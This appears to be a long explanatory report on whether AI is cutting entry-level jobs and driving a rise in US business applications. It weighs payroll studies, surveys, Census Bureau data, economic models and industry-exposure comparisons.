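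In the King's survey, 22% of British employers said they had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. The share was 29% among large employers and 9% among small ones. By June 2025, the job site Adzuna had also reported 32% fewer advertised entry-level vacancies in Britain than when ChatGPT appeared. But employers also cut back on junior staff when borrowing is expensive or sales are slow, so this drop alone can't show how much AI contributed.

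#### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known attempt to separate AI from these other causes. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment month by month. The first version, published in August 2025, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The drop was concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help people do them.

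The economists compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result. This also addresses many of the usual objections, including the idea that technology companies overhired during the pandemic. But employers might have cut junior office jobs in these years for reasons unrelated to AI. Like any comparison between groups, this one also doesn't measure total employment, and some of the young people who didn't become programmers may have found other work.

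In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had made no significant difference to Danish workers' pay or hours by the end of 2024. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and programming, and linked the answers to official records. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

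The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, while the American one found losses among those trying to get started. Both could be right if employers mostly kept their staff but hired fewer beginners. Denmark and the United States also have very different labor markets, and AI has improved a great deal since the Danish data ended. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London says his research on Britain also finds fewer job openings and fewer entry-level roles.

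### Whether the fear runs ahead of the evidence

People who think the fear is exaggerated can note that 27% of American workers worry about technology making their job obsolete, while AI accounts for less than 1% of recorded layoffs. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment would probably be well above 4%. Even the American payroll study found harm mainly among workers in their early twenties in certain occupations.

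The public's fear is mainly about future job losses. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so today's unemployment rate can't refute people's predictions. When King's surveyed the British public, 32% said AI was already mainly replacing workers, while 47% expected it to be doing so in five years.

Public opinion about who is most at risk also matches the early payroll data fairly well. When asked, 38% of the British public named junior and entry-level workers in professional roles, more than named any other group. Only 22% named people in routine manual jobs such as factory work, and 5% named skilled manual workers such as plumbers. Many respondents may have named junior professionals because of news coverage of the same data or of Amodei's forecast, though.

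The evidence supports the public's view of who is affected first, but it doesn't yet show how many people will lose work. The case for widespread personal fear is weaker, because for most established workers a recession or a badly run employer is probably still a greater threat over the next year than AI. The workers Gallup surveyed seem to weigh the risks similarly, since more of them worry about losing benefits (33%) than about technology making their job obsolete.

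Some of these predictions will be easy to check. The first workers in Makridis's data said in 2023 whether they expected to lose their job to technology within five years. By 2028, Gallup could find out how many of them had lost their job this way, and whether the worried workers predicted more accurately than the rest.

### How information changes worry and policy preferences

Experiments suggest that people worry more when they learn how much of their work a machine could do. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarizes several of these experiments. In one, Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers in Germany underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs. The researchers told a random half of them how automatable their occupation was. Those workers became more concerned about their future at work and more willing to take further training, especially if their occupation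 was highly automatable.

Better information therefore might not calm everyone. Employment figures might reassure someone who worries because of an exaggerated headline, but a payroll clerk who has never thought about automation may have good reason to worry more after learning about it.

Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh (2022) found that information about automation increased support for redistribution (taxes and benefits that move money from richer to poorer people). It had little effect on whether people planned to retrain. This differs from the German result, perhaps because the two experiments took place in different countries and gave people different information. Retraining also takes time and money, and it may seem pointless to someone who thinks AI will soon learn the next occupation too.

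Karen Jeffrey (2021) found that policy preferences also depend on how researchers describe automation. In the King's survey, 53% of the British public supported funding retraining with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Support might have been lower if the question had called the same measure a tax on new technology.

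## Why AI might lead more people to start small businesses

The same AI that replaces an employer's bookkeeper can keep the books for a new café that couldn't afford to hire a bookkeeper. Some people who expect this to lead to more small businesses sell AI, but the argument also draws on the work of an economist who does not sell it.

### Who makes the argument

Technology executives often predict that one person with AI will someday build a billion-dollar company. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for the part of OpenAI that lets other companies build its models into their products, thinks they overlook how much easier it would then be to build a small company, which he considers the bigger change. In *Engineers are becoming sorcerers*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, he suggested that alongside a single one-person billion-dollar company, there might be a hundred $100 million companies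 and tens of thousands of $10 million ones. Most of these would disappoint venture capital funds, which look for investments that return at least a hundred times their money, but a $10 million business could support its owner for life.

The podcast's host doubted that one person could run a billion-dollar company, because customers' support requests alone would be overwhelming. Wu replied that ten or twenty tiny firms might each make support software for businesses just like the host's, and he could buy whichever suited him. Small companies would then also be each other's customers, so an increase in their number could create demand for more of them. Wu said that forecasts this far ahead were very uncertain.

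OpenAI's own paper, *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), is more cautious. It suggests that the result may be "modest businesses" that open sooner, or that survive because the owner can keep up with the work. It relies on Wadman's *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (2026), which used software to classify a month of messages from more than 300,000 randomly chosen American users. Wadman estimated that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Consultancies, agencies and shops were the most common kinds.

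But 71% of these people already had a business. The other 1.2 million or so were exploring an idea, and asking a chatbot about an idea doesn't mean they will start a business. The count also can't show how many of them would have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI could help people with some training do work that now requires a doctor, lawyer or programmer. His example is the American nurse practitioner, who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. He also cites Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, in which the weakest writers who used ChatGPT did about as well as the typical writer without it. In another study, new customer service agents who used AI became as good in three months as others did in ten.

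Autor doesn't discuss starting firms, so the link to small business is an inference. If AI lets a paralegal handle simple contracts, she might open her own office instead of working for a lawyer, though the law might forbid it. To take on some of doctors' work, nurse practitioners needed new training programs, a certification system and changes to medical regulations, which the doctors' lobby fought. Autor says his thesis is a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

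Wu and OpenAI have a commercial interest. Startups pay to build on OpenAI's models, and two months after its paper, OpenAI announced training and special offers for small businesses in *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026), encouraging owners to give ChatGPT work they would otherwise outsource. Autor has no product to sell, but he has received research support from a Google fellowship program and from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026).

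### How AI could make small firms viable

A founder used to need a lawyer, an accountant, a designer and a programmer before making a sale. Axios' *Go start a business*, a column by one of the news site's founders, describes how AI can instead explain the common types of company, draft the agreement between the owners, build a financial forecast, design a logo, write the advertising and produce a working prototype. The columnist estimates that work that took weeks when he helped start Axios would now take hours.

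That is one enthusiast's estimate, and his claim that capital is no longer a barrier fits a consultant better than a restaurant owner, who still needs a kitchen. Founders also have to know enough to check the AI's work. Autor compares AI to a YouTube video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful if the viewer understands wiring but dangerous otherwise. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes a New York University experiment in which business students tried to build startups with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). J.P. Eggers, who helped run it, said the students had to take much of the output on faith because nobody had specialist knowledge in so many fields.

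AI can also make a business cheaper to run after it opens. Among ChatGPT users who already had a business, Wadman found that marketing made up 26% of use, customer communication 11%, and legal questions and compliance 10%. Accounting wasn't among the top five uses, although the paper describes ChatGPT as a bookkeeper.

Lower running costs let a business make a profit at a smaller size. Suppose a shop pays $40,000 a year for part-time help with its website, advertising and paperwork, and makes $20 on each sale before those costs. It needs 2,000 sales a year before the owner earns anything. If AI cuts the bill to $10,000, the shop needs only 500.

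Even so, AI won't necessarily make the typical firm smaller. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that when AI gets better at coordinating work, firms generally prefer to be larger. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will enlarge some firms and shrink others, depending on how quickly knowledge in their field goes out of date. New firms were also getting smaller before ChatGPT. Eggers told Nolan that a one-year-old company had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago, but only three or four a few years ago. Nolan attributes the decline to technology and the growing use of freelancers.

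#### A founder who served a neglected market

When a product costs less to make, a smaller group of customers can cover its cost. Dana Snyder, one of the founders Nolan interviewed, runs Positive Equation, a consultancy for nonprofits. About 93% of American nonprofits are too small to afford a human consultant. Snyder had no technical background, but she spent six months using an AI coding tool to build a platform that guides these organizations through setting up a monthly donation program. It suggests fundraising strategies, plans messages to donors and proposes names for the program. Most of her clients now use the platform, and nobody else works for the company full time.

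Snyder's case fits Autor's argument well, because she already knew fundraising and AI supplied the programming. It is weaker evidence that AI leads people to start businesses, since she had one before she built the platform. Nolan gives no profit figures, and reporters rarely profile people whose platforms attracted no customers. Snyder has probably displaced few consultants, since most of the nonprofits she is targeting couldn't have hired one.

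### When starting a business pays

The choice between a job and a business comes down to a simple rule. A person should start a business if

expected yearly profit − yearly start-up cost > expected wage

Profit means sales minus running costs. The yearly start-up cost is the money needed to start the business divided by the number of years it will probably last. The expected wage is the salary multiplied by the chance of earning it, so a $55,000 salary with a 15% risk of no wage gives 0.85 × $55,000 = $46,750. The figures in the table are invented.

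| Situation | Profit | Start-up cost | Left for the founder | Expected wage | Start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | No |
| AI cuts the start-up cost | $60,000 | $2,000 | $58,000 | $55,000 | Yes |
| The job becomes risky, with no fall in cost | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $46,750 | Yes |
| Cheaper start, but competition cuts profit | $50,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $55,000 | No |
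| Cheaper start, competition and a risky job | $50,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $46,750 | Yes |

In the second row, the founder starts a business because the opportunity has improved. In the third, the business is no better than before, but she starts it because she risks losing her wage. Government records would count one new business in either case. Neither change has to be large. In this example, a start-up cost below $5,000 or a risk above about 9% is enough.

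The pushed founder makes a sensible choice but may still end up worse off. In the last row, she expects $48,000 from her business, $7,000 less than her old salary, but starts it anyway because the salary is no longer safe. A rise in new businesses can therefore be a sign of the job losses people fear.

The rule leaves out a lot. Some people would accept less money to be their own boss, and unemployment benefits make losing a job less costly. Expected profit is also an average, so it doesn't show the risk. An expected profit of $60,000 could mean a one-in-five chance of making $300,000 and a four-in-five chance of making nothing, which few people without savings could risk. AI can make it cheaper to start a business, but it doesn't cover the owner's living expenses if the business fails.

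### Whether there would be enough customers

New businesses need customers, and people who lose their jobs have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In its illustrative example, a company saves $70 by replacing a worker paid $100 with AI costing $30. The worker finds other income worth $30, so she is $70 poorer, and she would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 in sales, but if ten equal companies share the loss, the one that replaced her loses only $3.50. Each company therefore has good reason to keep automating, even though together they automate more than is good for their own profits.

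New firms don't solve the problem in this model, because each has the same incentive to automate, and when more companies share the lost sales, each has less reason to limit automation. But the model assumes that new firms make the same product as everyone else, so it leaves out someone like Snyder, who sells something new to people who weren't buying before. The problem would also shrink if laid-off workers earned a living from their own businesses, because they would replace more of their lost income. The objection is therefore strongest if most new businesses earn very little, which is the point in dispute.

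In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht rejects the idea that AI could destroy demand. He is responding to a widely read scenario in which AI layoffs bring 10% unemployment by 2028. He argues that every dollar of output is somebody's income, so money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who spend or invest it. Customers also gain from lower prices.

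This is a good reply to the claim that total spending must collapse, but it is less reassuring for a hairdresser in a town that has just lost its call center. A small business depends on what its own customers can afford. Total spending can hold up while those customers cut back, since the owners may put their money into data centers hundreds of miles away.

### Crowded markets

If AI makes it cheaper for one person to start a business, it does the same for her competitors. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models people who make apps and other digital products for customers with limited attention. New builders keep arriving until the average one only just covers the cost of entry. The number of builders is then

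B = pA / k − z

where A is the total attention available, p is what a unit of attention earns, k is the cost of entry, and z stands for customers' tendency to stick with what they have. With A = 10,000, p = 1, k = 1 and z = 100, there is room for 9,900 builders, each earning 1. If AI cuts the cost of entry to 0.2, the number rises to 49,900, but each earns only 0.2. There are five times as many businesses and the average one still makes no profit.

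If the cost of entry includes the wage a founder gives up, a founder who makes "no profit" still earns as much as she would in a job. In the earlier example, with a start-up cost of $2,000, people with secure jobs would keep entering until profit before entry costs fell to $57,000. People with a 15% risk of having no wage would keep entering until it fell to $48,750. Fear of layoffs could therefore crowd a market more than cheap tools would alone, and everyone already in it would earn less.

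App stores show some signs of this. Tilley of The Information found that developers published 235,800 new apps in Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. But downloads grew only 2% in the first half of the year, according to MacStories' *App Store Chaos*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but none in total use.

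The crowding objection is strongest for software that many people could make, because apps compete with others from all over the world. It is weaker for specialized tools and for local services such as plumbing, where businesses compete only with others nearby. Catovic also notes that builders can avoid some of the crowding by making products that complement existing ones.

### Customers who do the work themselves

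A nonprofit that can use Snyder's platform can also ask a chatbot to plan its donation program. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because the organization could build it with AI. The paper also reports that Fiverr, a website where people hire freelancers, lost 21.9% of its active buyers in a year, a loss Fiverr's managers partly blamed on AI.

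Wu predicts that companies will buy more from small specialists, but customers might instead use AI to build their own tools. National figures give Wu's prediction some support, since packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. A customer who builds her own tool also has to check it, keep it secure and fix it when it breaks. Malo and colleagues describe a project that used AI to produce 12 rivals to programs such as Photoshop and Word in 12 days, but its developers rated the typical one only half ready for real work. Many customers will still pay someone else to take responsibility for their software, though perhaps not as much as before.

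In an interview on the podcast 3 Takeaways, Autor said that cheaper translation is good for businesses that use it but bad for translators. Many freelancers run one-person businesses selling translation, copywriting or design, which AI also makes cheaper. AI could close some of these businesses while helping people open cafés and online shops.

### Established companies and AI suppliers

Large companies can use AI too, and they already have customers, data and a known name. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a company could use data from its agents' work to improve them, which would lower its costs and help it grow. Catovic's simulation of the App Store suggests that popularity matters as well. When only quality attracted customers, the top 1% of publishers got about 9% of downloads, compared with about 70% in reality. The simulation came close to the real figure only when apps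 that already had many users attracted more.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, found that more small firms and fewer large ones started up in China after ChatGPT came out. But counts of new firms are weak evidence of whether existing large companies lost customers. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that teams still have the advantage in quality. Maor Shlomo, a founder in Nolan's article, built the software company Base44 in four months without employees. Soon after its launch, he sold it to the much larger company Wix for $80 million, partly because he needed Wix's marketing expertise, so Base44 is no longer an independent business.

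Small firms also depend on whoever sells them AI. The founder who paid $2,000 to get started was only $3,000 a year better off than in her job, so a price rise of $250 a month would wipe out her gain. Nolan reports that some lean startups already spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on AI. A supplier may also compete with its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells AI to app developers and offers its own app, which gives it a reason to hinder those developers in ways other than price, such as slower service.

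The danger is smaller if a firm can easily change suppliers. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its largest supplier accounts for only 19% of use, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains. But developers who choose OpenRouter probably find switching unusually easy. The same paper puts the three largest cloud companies' combined market share at 63%, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that competing models may run on the same company's cloud or chips. A café owner who uses a chatbot to write advertisements can switch to another in an afternoon, while a founder who has designed her whole product around one model may need months. Wu's forecast includes this dependence, since he imagines a handful of big companies, presumably including OpenAI, providing the platforms for all the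 small ones.

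## What counts of new businesses show

Americans are applying to start businesses at a record rate. Applications jumped in the summer of 2020 and stayed high, then began climbing again in early 2025. AI may have helped cause the later rise, but the earlier one was larger and happened before ChatGPT existed.

### Applications since 2018

| Period | Business applications per month |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 292,000 |
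| 2021 | 451,000 |
| 2022 | 424,000 |
| 2023 | 457,000 |
| 2024 | 434,000 |
| 2025 | 468,000 |
| October 2026 | 502,000 |

*Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) gives the average for 2018–2019, and *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the October figure. The other rows are the yearly totals in FRED's *Business Applications* (2026) divided by 12. FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, republishes the Census Bureau's figures.

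The October 2026 figure was 209,000 above the 2018–2019 average, but the 2021 figure was already 158,000 above it. About three-quarters of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Applications rose in 2023, fell in 2024, and reached a low of 424,000 a month in early 2025, according to FRED's quarterly averages. They then rose every quarter, to 510,000 a month by the end of that year. Growth looks larger when measured from that low. October 2026 was 18% above the first quarter of 2025, but only 10% above the 2023 average.

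The U.S. Census Bureau counted 578,926 business applications in July 2026, the most in the current run of months above 500,000. The count fell to 534,947 by September and by another 6% in October, the seventh month of that run.

Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs* gives a total of 3.23 million business applications for the first half of 2026, the most for any first half on record. The bureau's monthly releases support the record, but their seasonally adjusted figures add up to about 3.1 million, or 513,000 a month. The higher total is presumably the raw count, since people file more applications in the first half of the year.

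Pringle (2026), in *Business formations hit all-time high as 'under-employed' Americans turn to side hustles*, reported that a record 624,915 new companies registered in March. These were applications for new companies, not working companies, and the count was not seasonally adjusted. The adjusted figure was below 500,000.

### Why growth rates for likely employers disagree

Reports on applications to start businesses likely to have employees seem to contradict each other. Fortune (2026) cited a Bank of America Institute finding that these applications grew 15.1% in the year to January 2026. *The Economy Explained* (2026), by the payroll software company Gusto, put the growth at 5.2% in the year to June. The stock exchange company Nasdaq called the applications largely flat.

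Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of months. The Internal Revenue Service's online application system was down from December 27, 2024, to January 2, 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau warns that this affected its January 2025 figures. Growth measured from that month therefore looks higher than it should. The growth rates below are calculated from the monthly counts in FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026) and *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026).

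| Period | Likely-employer applications | Applications with a date for first wages |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 | +15.6% | −4.4% |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | +5.6% | −14.3% |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | +6.7% | −15.4% |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | +3.2% | −8.1% |

So likely-employer applications have grown by perhaps 3% to 7% over a year, which analysts could fairly call either growth or flat. The outage also hid most of the fall in applications from people who plan to pay wages. Fortune's article reported a 4.4% fall, but a month later the figure was 14.3%.

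The two columns can move in opposite directions because corporations and restaurants count as likely employers whether or not they plan to hire.

Business applications that give a date for first wages are the better guide to hiring. They fell from an average of about 77,000 a month in 2006 to 40,000 a month in 2019, and there were 34,131 in October 2026. AI can't explain a decline that began before the 2008 financial crisis. It may have contributed to the latest drop, but applications fell 16% between July and September 2025, which is very sudden for the effect of a technology that people adopted gradually.

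#### The change of definition

Comparisons over time can also mislead because, in February 2026, the bureau stopped counting businesses that sell over the internet as likely employers. It revised its figures for earlier years too, but old articles and downloads still contain the previous ones. FRED's older version gives 197,091 likely-employer applications for September 2025, while the current version gives 140,816. Comparing September 2026 with the older figure would show a 25% fall instead of the 5% rise in the current data.

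The revision also reverses the trend for 2025. In an older copy of the series, FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2025), applications from likely employers grew 10% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. In the current series, they fell 3%. The bureau updated its industry codes at the same time, so online sellers may not account for the whole difference, but most of the apparent growth was probably people registering to sell things online.

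### Nasdaq's analysis of one-person businesses

In June 2026, Nasdaq (2026) published the best-known attempt to connect the recent rise with AI. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* reports that Nasdaq found applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from firms likely to hire had barely changed. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services.

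Michael Normyle explained his research in a podcast, *The One-Person Business Boom* (Praissman and Normyle, 2026). He compared the growth in Census Bureau business applications in each industry with that industry's use of AI and exposure to it. He thinks the rise began in early 2025 because people had had two years to get used to AI, and because better models and coding agents arrived around then. A founder who would once have needed to hire someone could now pay about $200 a month for an AI subscription.

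Public data support his description of who is applying. Monthly applications rose by about 77,000 between the first quarter of 2025 and October 2026, and 69,000 of those came from outside the likely-employer group. But Nasdaq's "one-person firms" are all the applicants outside that group, including three friends who set up a partnership with no payroll and, now, the online sellers whom the bureau removed from the likely employers.

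The size of the rise also depends on the month. Normyle put it at about 60,000 extra applications a month in his first report and 90,000 by August. It must have been larger still in July, when total applications peaked, but the October figure was closer to his first estimate.

The industry pattern is more convincing. Information, finance and professional services together account for only 22% of all applications in the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), so if industries like these supply nearly half of the growth, they are growing much faster than the rest. The earlier boom was different. In *Application Accepted* (2026), John O'Trakoun of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond compared applications in February 2026 with each industry's 2010–2019 average. Over that longer period, the same three industries supplied only about 21% of the increase, and retail supplied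 the most.

Bank of America economists Bowley and Wadford (2026) report a similar pattern in *A new generation of business formation*. They find that total applications and applications with planned wages have diverged most clearly in the information industry, and they suggest that AI probably plays a role. Gusto's figures show that applications in that industry rose 44.6% in the year to June, but likely-employer applications rose only 4.7%. The industry is small, though, and supplied less than 6% of the total growth.

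### Other explanations

#### The pandemic and remote work

The pandemic explains much of why applications are so high, but not why they began rising again in 2025. Likely-employer applications more than doubled between April and July 2020, when many people had lost jobs and customers had moved online, but nothing similar happened in early 2025.

Like the United States, France had more new businesses after the pandemic. Its national statistics office counted about 815,000 in 2019 and 1.11 million in 2024, an increase of 36%. The French figures count registered businesses and the American ones count requests for a tax number, so the levels aren't comparable. Still, American tax rules can't have caused the rise in France, and most of the American increase came before 2025.

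Roam, which sells software to remote teams, argues that working from home gave millions of people the confidence to start their own businesses, and that AI and remote work now strengthen each other. Remote work suits consultants and programmers, so it would raise applications in much the same industries as AI would. The timing fits less well, because remote work was widespread for years before applications began their second climb. Remote work could have made people readier to use AI when better tools appeared, but it is unlikely to have caused the climb by itself.

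#### Online sellers and tax rules

Axios reports that changes in tax policy pushed some people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Someone who has sold candles on Etsy for five years may apply for a tax number because of a new rule, which adds one to the count of new businesses even though her customers and income are the same.

In the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), applications to start retail businesses fell by about 32,000 (29.7%) in one month. Total applications fell by about 31,000, so applications outside retail did not fall overall. Retail also accounted for more than half of the rebound between February and June. AI didn't get worse in February and better again by June, so it may not explain every monthly rise.

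Tax rules for online sellers can't explain the growth in professional services, however, because management consultants and similar businesses don't sell through sites like Etsy. According to Gusto, applications in that sector rose 30.8% in the year to June and accounted for more than a quarter of the growth in all applications.

#### A weak job market

A shortage of good jobs is harder to rule out. Pringle links the rise to under-employed Americans who need extra money, and Normyle accepts that some discouraged jobseekers may be starting businesses. Duprey notes that unemployment was low, at 4.1% in October, while consumers were very gloomy. He thinks many applicants still have jobs but feel insecure, and are using AI to build a backup income cheaply.

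Hiring was weak throughout the second climb, which fits the explanation that people started businesses because they couldn't find jobs. The industry pattern doesn't help much in distinguishing this explanation from AI, because a marketing manager who can't find a job is likely to offer marketing services, and marketing is also work that AI does well. The two explanations also overlap, since AI could be one reason for the weak hiring.

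Business applications also grew in industries that aren't obvious beneficiaries of AI, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause. Applications in construction rose 16.3% in the year to June and those in accommodation and food services rose 17.3%, both slightly more than the 15.6% rise overall. Builders can use chatbots to write quotes and restaurant owners can use them to plan menus, but something else, perhaps a need for income, was probably encouraging people to start businesses in many industries at once. Applications in professional services grew about twice as fast, and that extra growth is the part AI is most likely to have caused. Studies that try to isolate AI's effect also compare industries, but with more careful controls.

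### What founders say about AI

Gusto also surveyed 1,051 people who started businesses in 2025 (Terrazas (2026), in *2026 New Business Formation*). It found that 60% had used AI to help them launch, twice the share of two years earlier. Of those users, 75% had used it to develop ideas, 53% for administrative or legal tasks and 51% to set up operations. Half of all the founders surveyed said that AI had made starting up significantly faster or cheaper, but only 3% said they probably wouldn't have started without it.

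If 3% of all applicants were in that position, AI would account for about 15,000 of October's applications, or a fifth of the increase since early 2025.

The true share could be higher. Gusto surveyed founders on its own platform, and someone who never plans to hire has little need for payroll software, so the survey probably misses many of the solo founders behind the recent growth. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A founder who saved $8,000 by using AI may believe she would have started without it, though she might have kept putting it off at the higher price. Gen Z founders were five times as likely as baby boomers to say they probably wouldn't have started without AI.

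Founders' motives also bear on the job market. Few said they had started a business because they lost a job; the share was highest among Gen X founders, at 10%. But 51% of all founders wanted to build financial stability or an asset for the future, up from 42% a year earlier. This overtook being one's own boss as the most common motive, and it may mean that many founders were worried about relying on a job.

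The survey gives little support to the idea that founders avoid hiring because AI does the work. Among founders who didn't plan to add staff in 2026, AI ranked low as a reason, behind uncertain demand and costs. Other evidence for the idea is also weak. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* describes research by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that the typical startup with early investors shrank from five employees to four in the first quarter of 2023. That was only one quarter after ChatGPT's release, and Citadel notes that interest rates were rising and demand for workers was softening then.

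### From an application to a living

#### How many applicants become employers

The Census Bureau projects that 27,867 of October's applicants, or 5.6%, will have employees within a year. The average since 2005 is 10.2%, according to the comparison website Finder. The bureau projected that 29,741 of June's applicants would have employees after one year and 41,042, or 7.7%, after two.

The number of projected employers changes much less from month to month than the number of applications. In July, applications rose 8.1% but projected employers rose only 0.7%. In October, applications fell 6.0% and projected employers fell 1.8%. Most of the monthly change comes from applicants the bureau doesn't expect to hire anyone.

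The bureau can't yet check these projections for founders in the AI period, because its records of actual hiring within a year end with people who applied in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Later founders may hire less often than projected if AI does some of the work, or more often if AI helps their businesses grow.

O'Trakoun is fairly optimistic that a boom in applications can become a boom in real businesses, because openings of new workplaces have historically moved closely with applications. His colleague Chen Yeh found that the pandemic surge in applications led to more openings and more jobs. But O'Trakoun's data on openings end in the second quarter of 2025, just as the second climb in applications began, and that climb contains far fewer likely employers.

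#### How long they last

Survival statistics mostly cover businesses with employees. One example is the early survival rate that the Kauffman Foundation's *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2026) traces back to 1996. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly a fifth of new workplaces close within a year and about half close within five. If October's applicants follow that pattern, about 56 in every 1,000 will become employers within a year, and about 28 of those will still be open five years later.

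No such rate exists for most of the other 944. Some will never open, and some will do well for decades without hiring. A one-person business may also close without having failed. A freelance designer who takes a job after two years has closed a business, but she may have started it only to earn money while she looked for work.

#### How much they earn

In 2022, the United States had 29.8 million businesses without employees, and together they took in $1.7 trillion, according to Census Bureau figures in Korea Daily's *AI-driven Entrepreneurship Boosts One-person Business Growth*. That gives an average of

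$1.7 trillion / 29.8 million = about $57,000 a year

The $57,000 is revenue, not salary, and the owner has to pay all the business's costs out of it. A consultant might keep most of it, while someone who buys shoes wholesale and resells them online might keep $8,000.

A few large businesses can also raise the average far above what is typical. If nine owners take in $20,000 each and a tenth takes in $390,000, the average is $57,000, nearly three times what most of them take in. Many owners have another job or a pension and work on the business only at weekends, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the business has failed or that its owner is poor.

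The most famous AI-assisted businesses are even less typical. PYMNTS reports that Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, at home in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. He used AI for programming, advertising and customer service, and paid other companies to supply the doctors and pharmacies. In its first full year Medvi had $401 million in sales, as much as 7,000 average nonemployer businesses combined, and its only hire was his brother. Such cases show that one person can now build a very large business, but they don't indicate what the next applicant will earn.

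Solo businesses can also create work for others without having a payroll, for example by hiring a freelance photographer. This work doesn't appear in counts of employers. Gusto estimates that solo businesses pay contractors $72 billion a year, and that more than four in ten pay at least one.

The smallest firms are growing slowly. In a May 2026 report by PYMNTS's research arm, small businesses with more than $1 million in yearly revenue reported average revenue growth of 13.7%, while those with less than $150,000 reported 0.6%. Gusto's figures on consumer spending imply that prices rose by about 4% over the year, so the average business in the smaller group probably saw its revenue fall after inflation.

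## What studies of AI's effect on new businesses find

Economists have compared industries, neighborhoods and founders that AI affects a lot with those it affects less, to separate its effect from other reasons people start businesses. Most find more new businesses where AI is most useful. These additional businesses are small, and the evidence that they do well or create many jobs is much weaker than the evidence for the increase itself.

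### American industries that use AI more

The most detailed American study is by Bena and colleagues. They used data on what people use Claude for to split industries into a half more exposed to AI and a half less exposed, then compared new businesses in each before and after generative AI arrived in the second half of 2022.

The more exposed half of industries is a broad group. Exposure scores range from 0.0008 for coal mines to 0.12 for software publishers, but the dividing line is at about 0.004, close to the score for car dealers. Taxi and limousine services are among the ten most exposed industries, presumably because ride-hailing companies employ programmers. So any effect on "high-exposure industries" is an average over software companies and many businesses where AI does little.

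Bena and colleagues used two sources and got very different results. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors they report.

| | Census Bureau applications | Data Axle business directory |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Applications, monthly | New firms with one location, yearly |
| Period | January 2020 to April 2025 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Detail | About 20 broad sectors | 286 narrow industries |
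| Extra growth in the more exposed half | 3.8% | Over 20% |
| 95% range | 1% to 7% | 4% to 47% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how finely each source divides industries. The Census Bureau's information sector groups software publishers with film studios and broadcasters, so a boom in software looks smaller when averaged with industries where little changed. The sources also count different things. The Census Bureau counts application forms, while Data Axle lists businesses it has found through sources such as state registrations and phone connections.

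The 20% figure also gives tiny industries as much weight as huge ones. The narrow industries averaged 63 new firms a year, but the median was seven, and more than a fifth of the yearly counts were zero. The researchers added one to every count to allow for the zeros, then used percentage changes, so an industry that went from three new firms to five counted as much as one that went from 599 to 899. The total number of new firms could therefore have risen by much more or much less than 20%.

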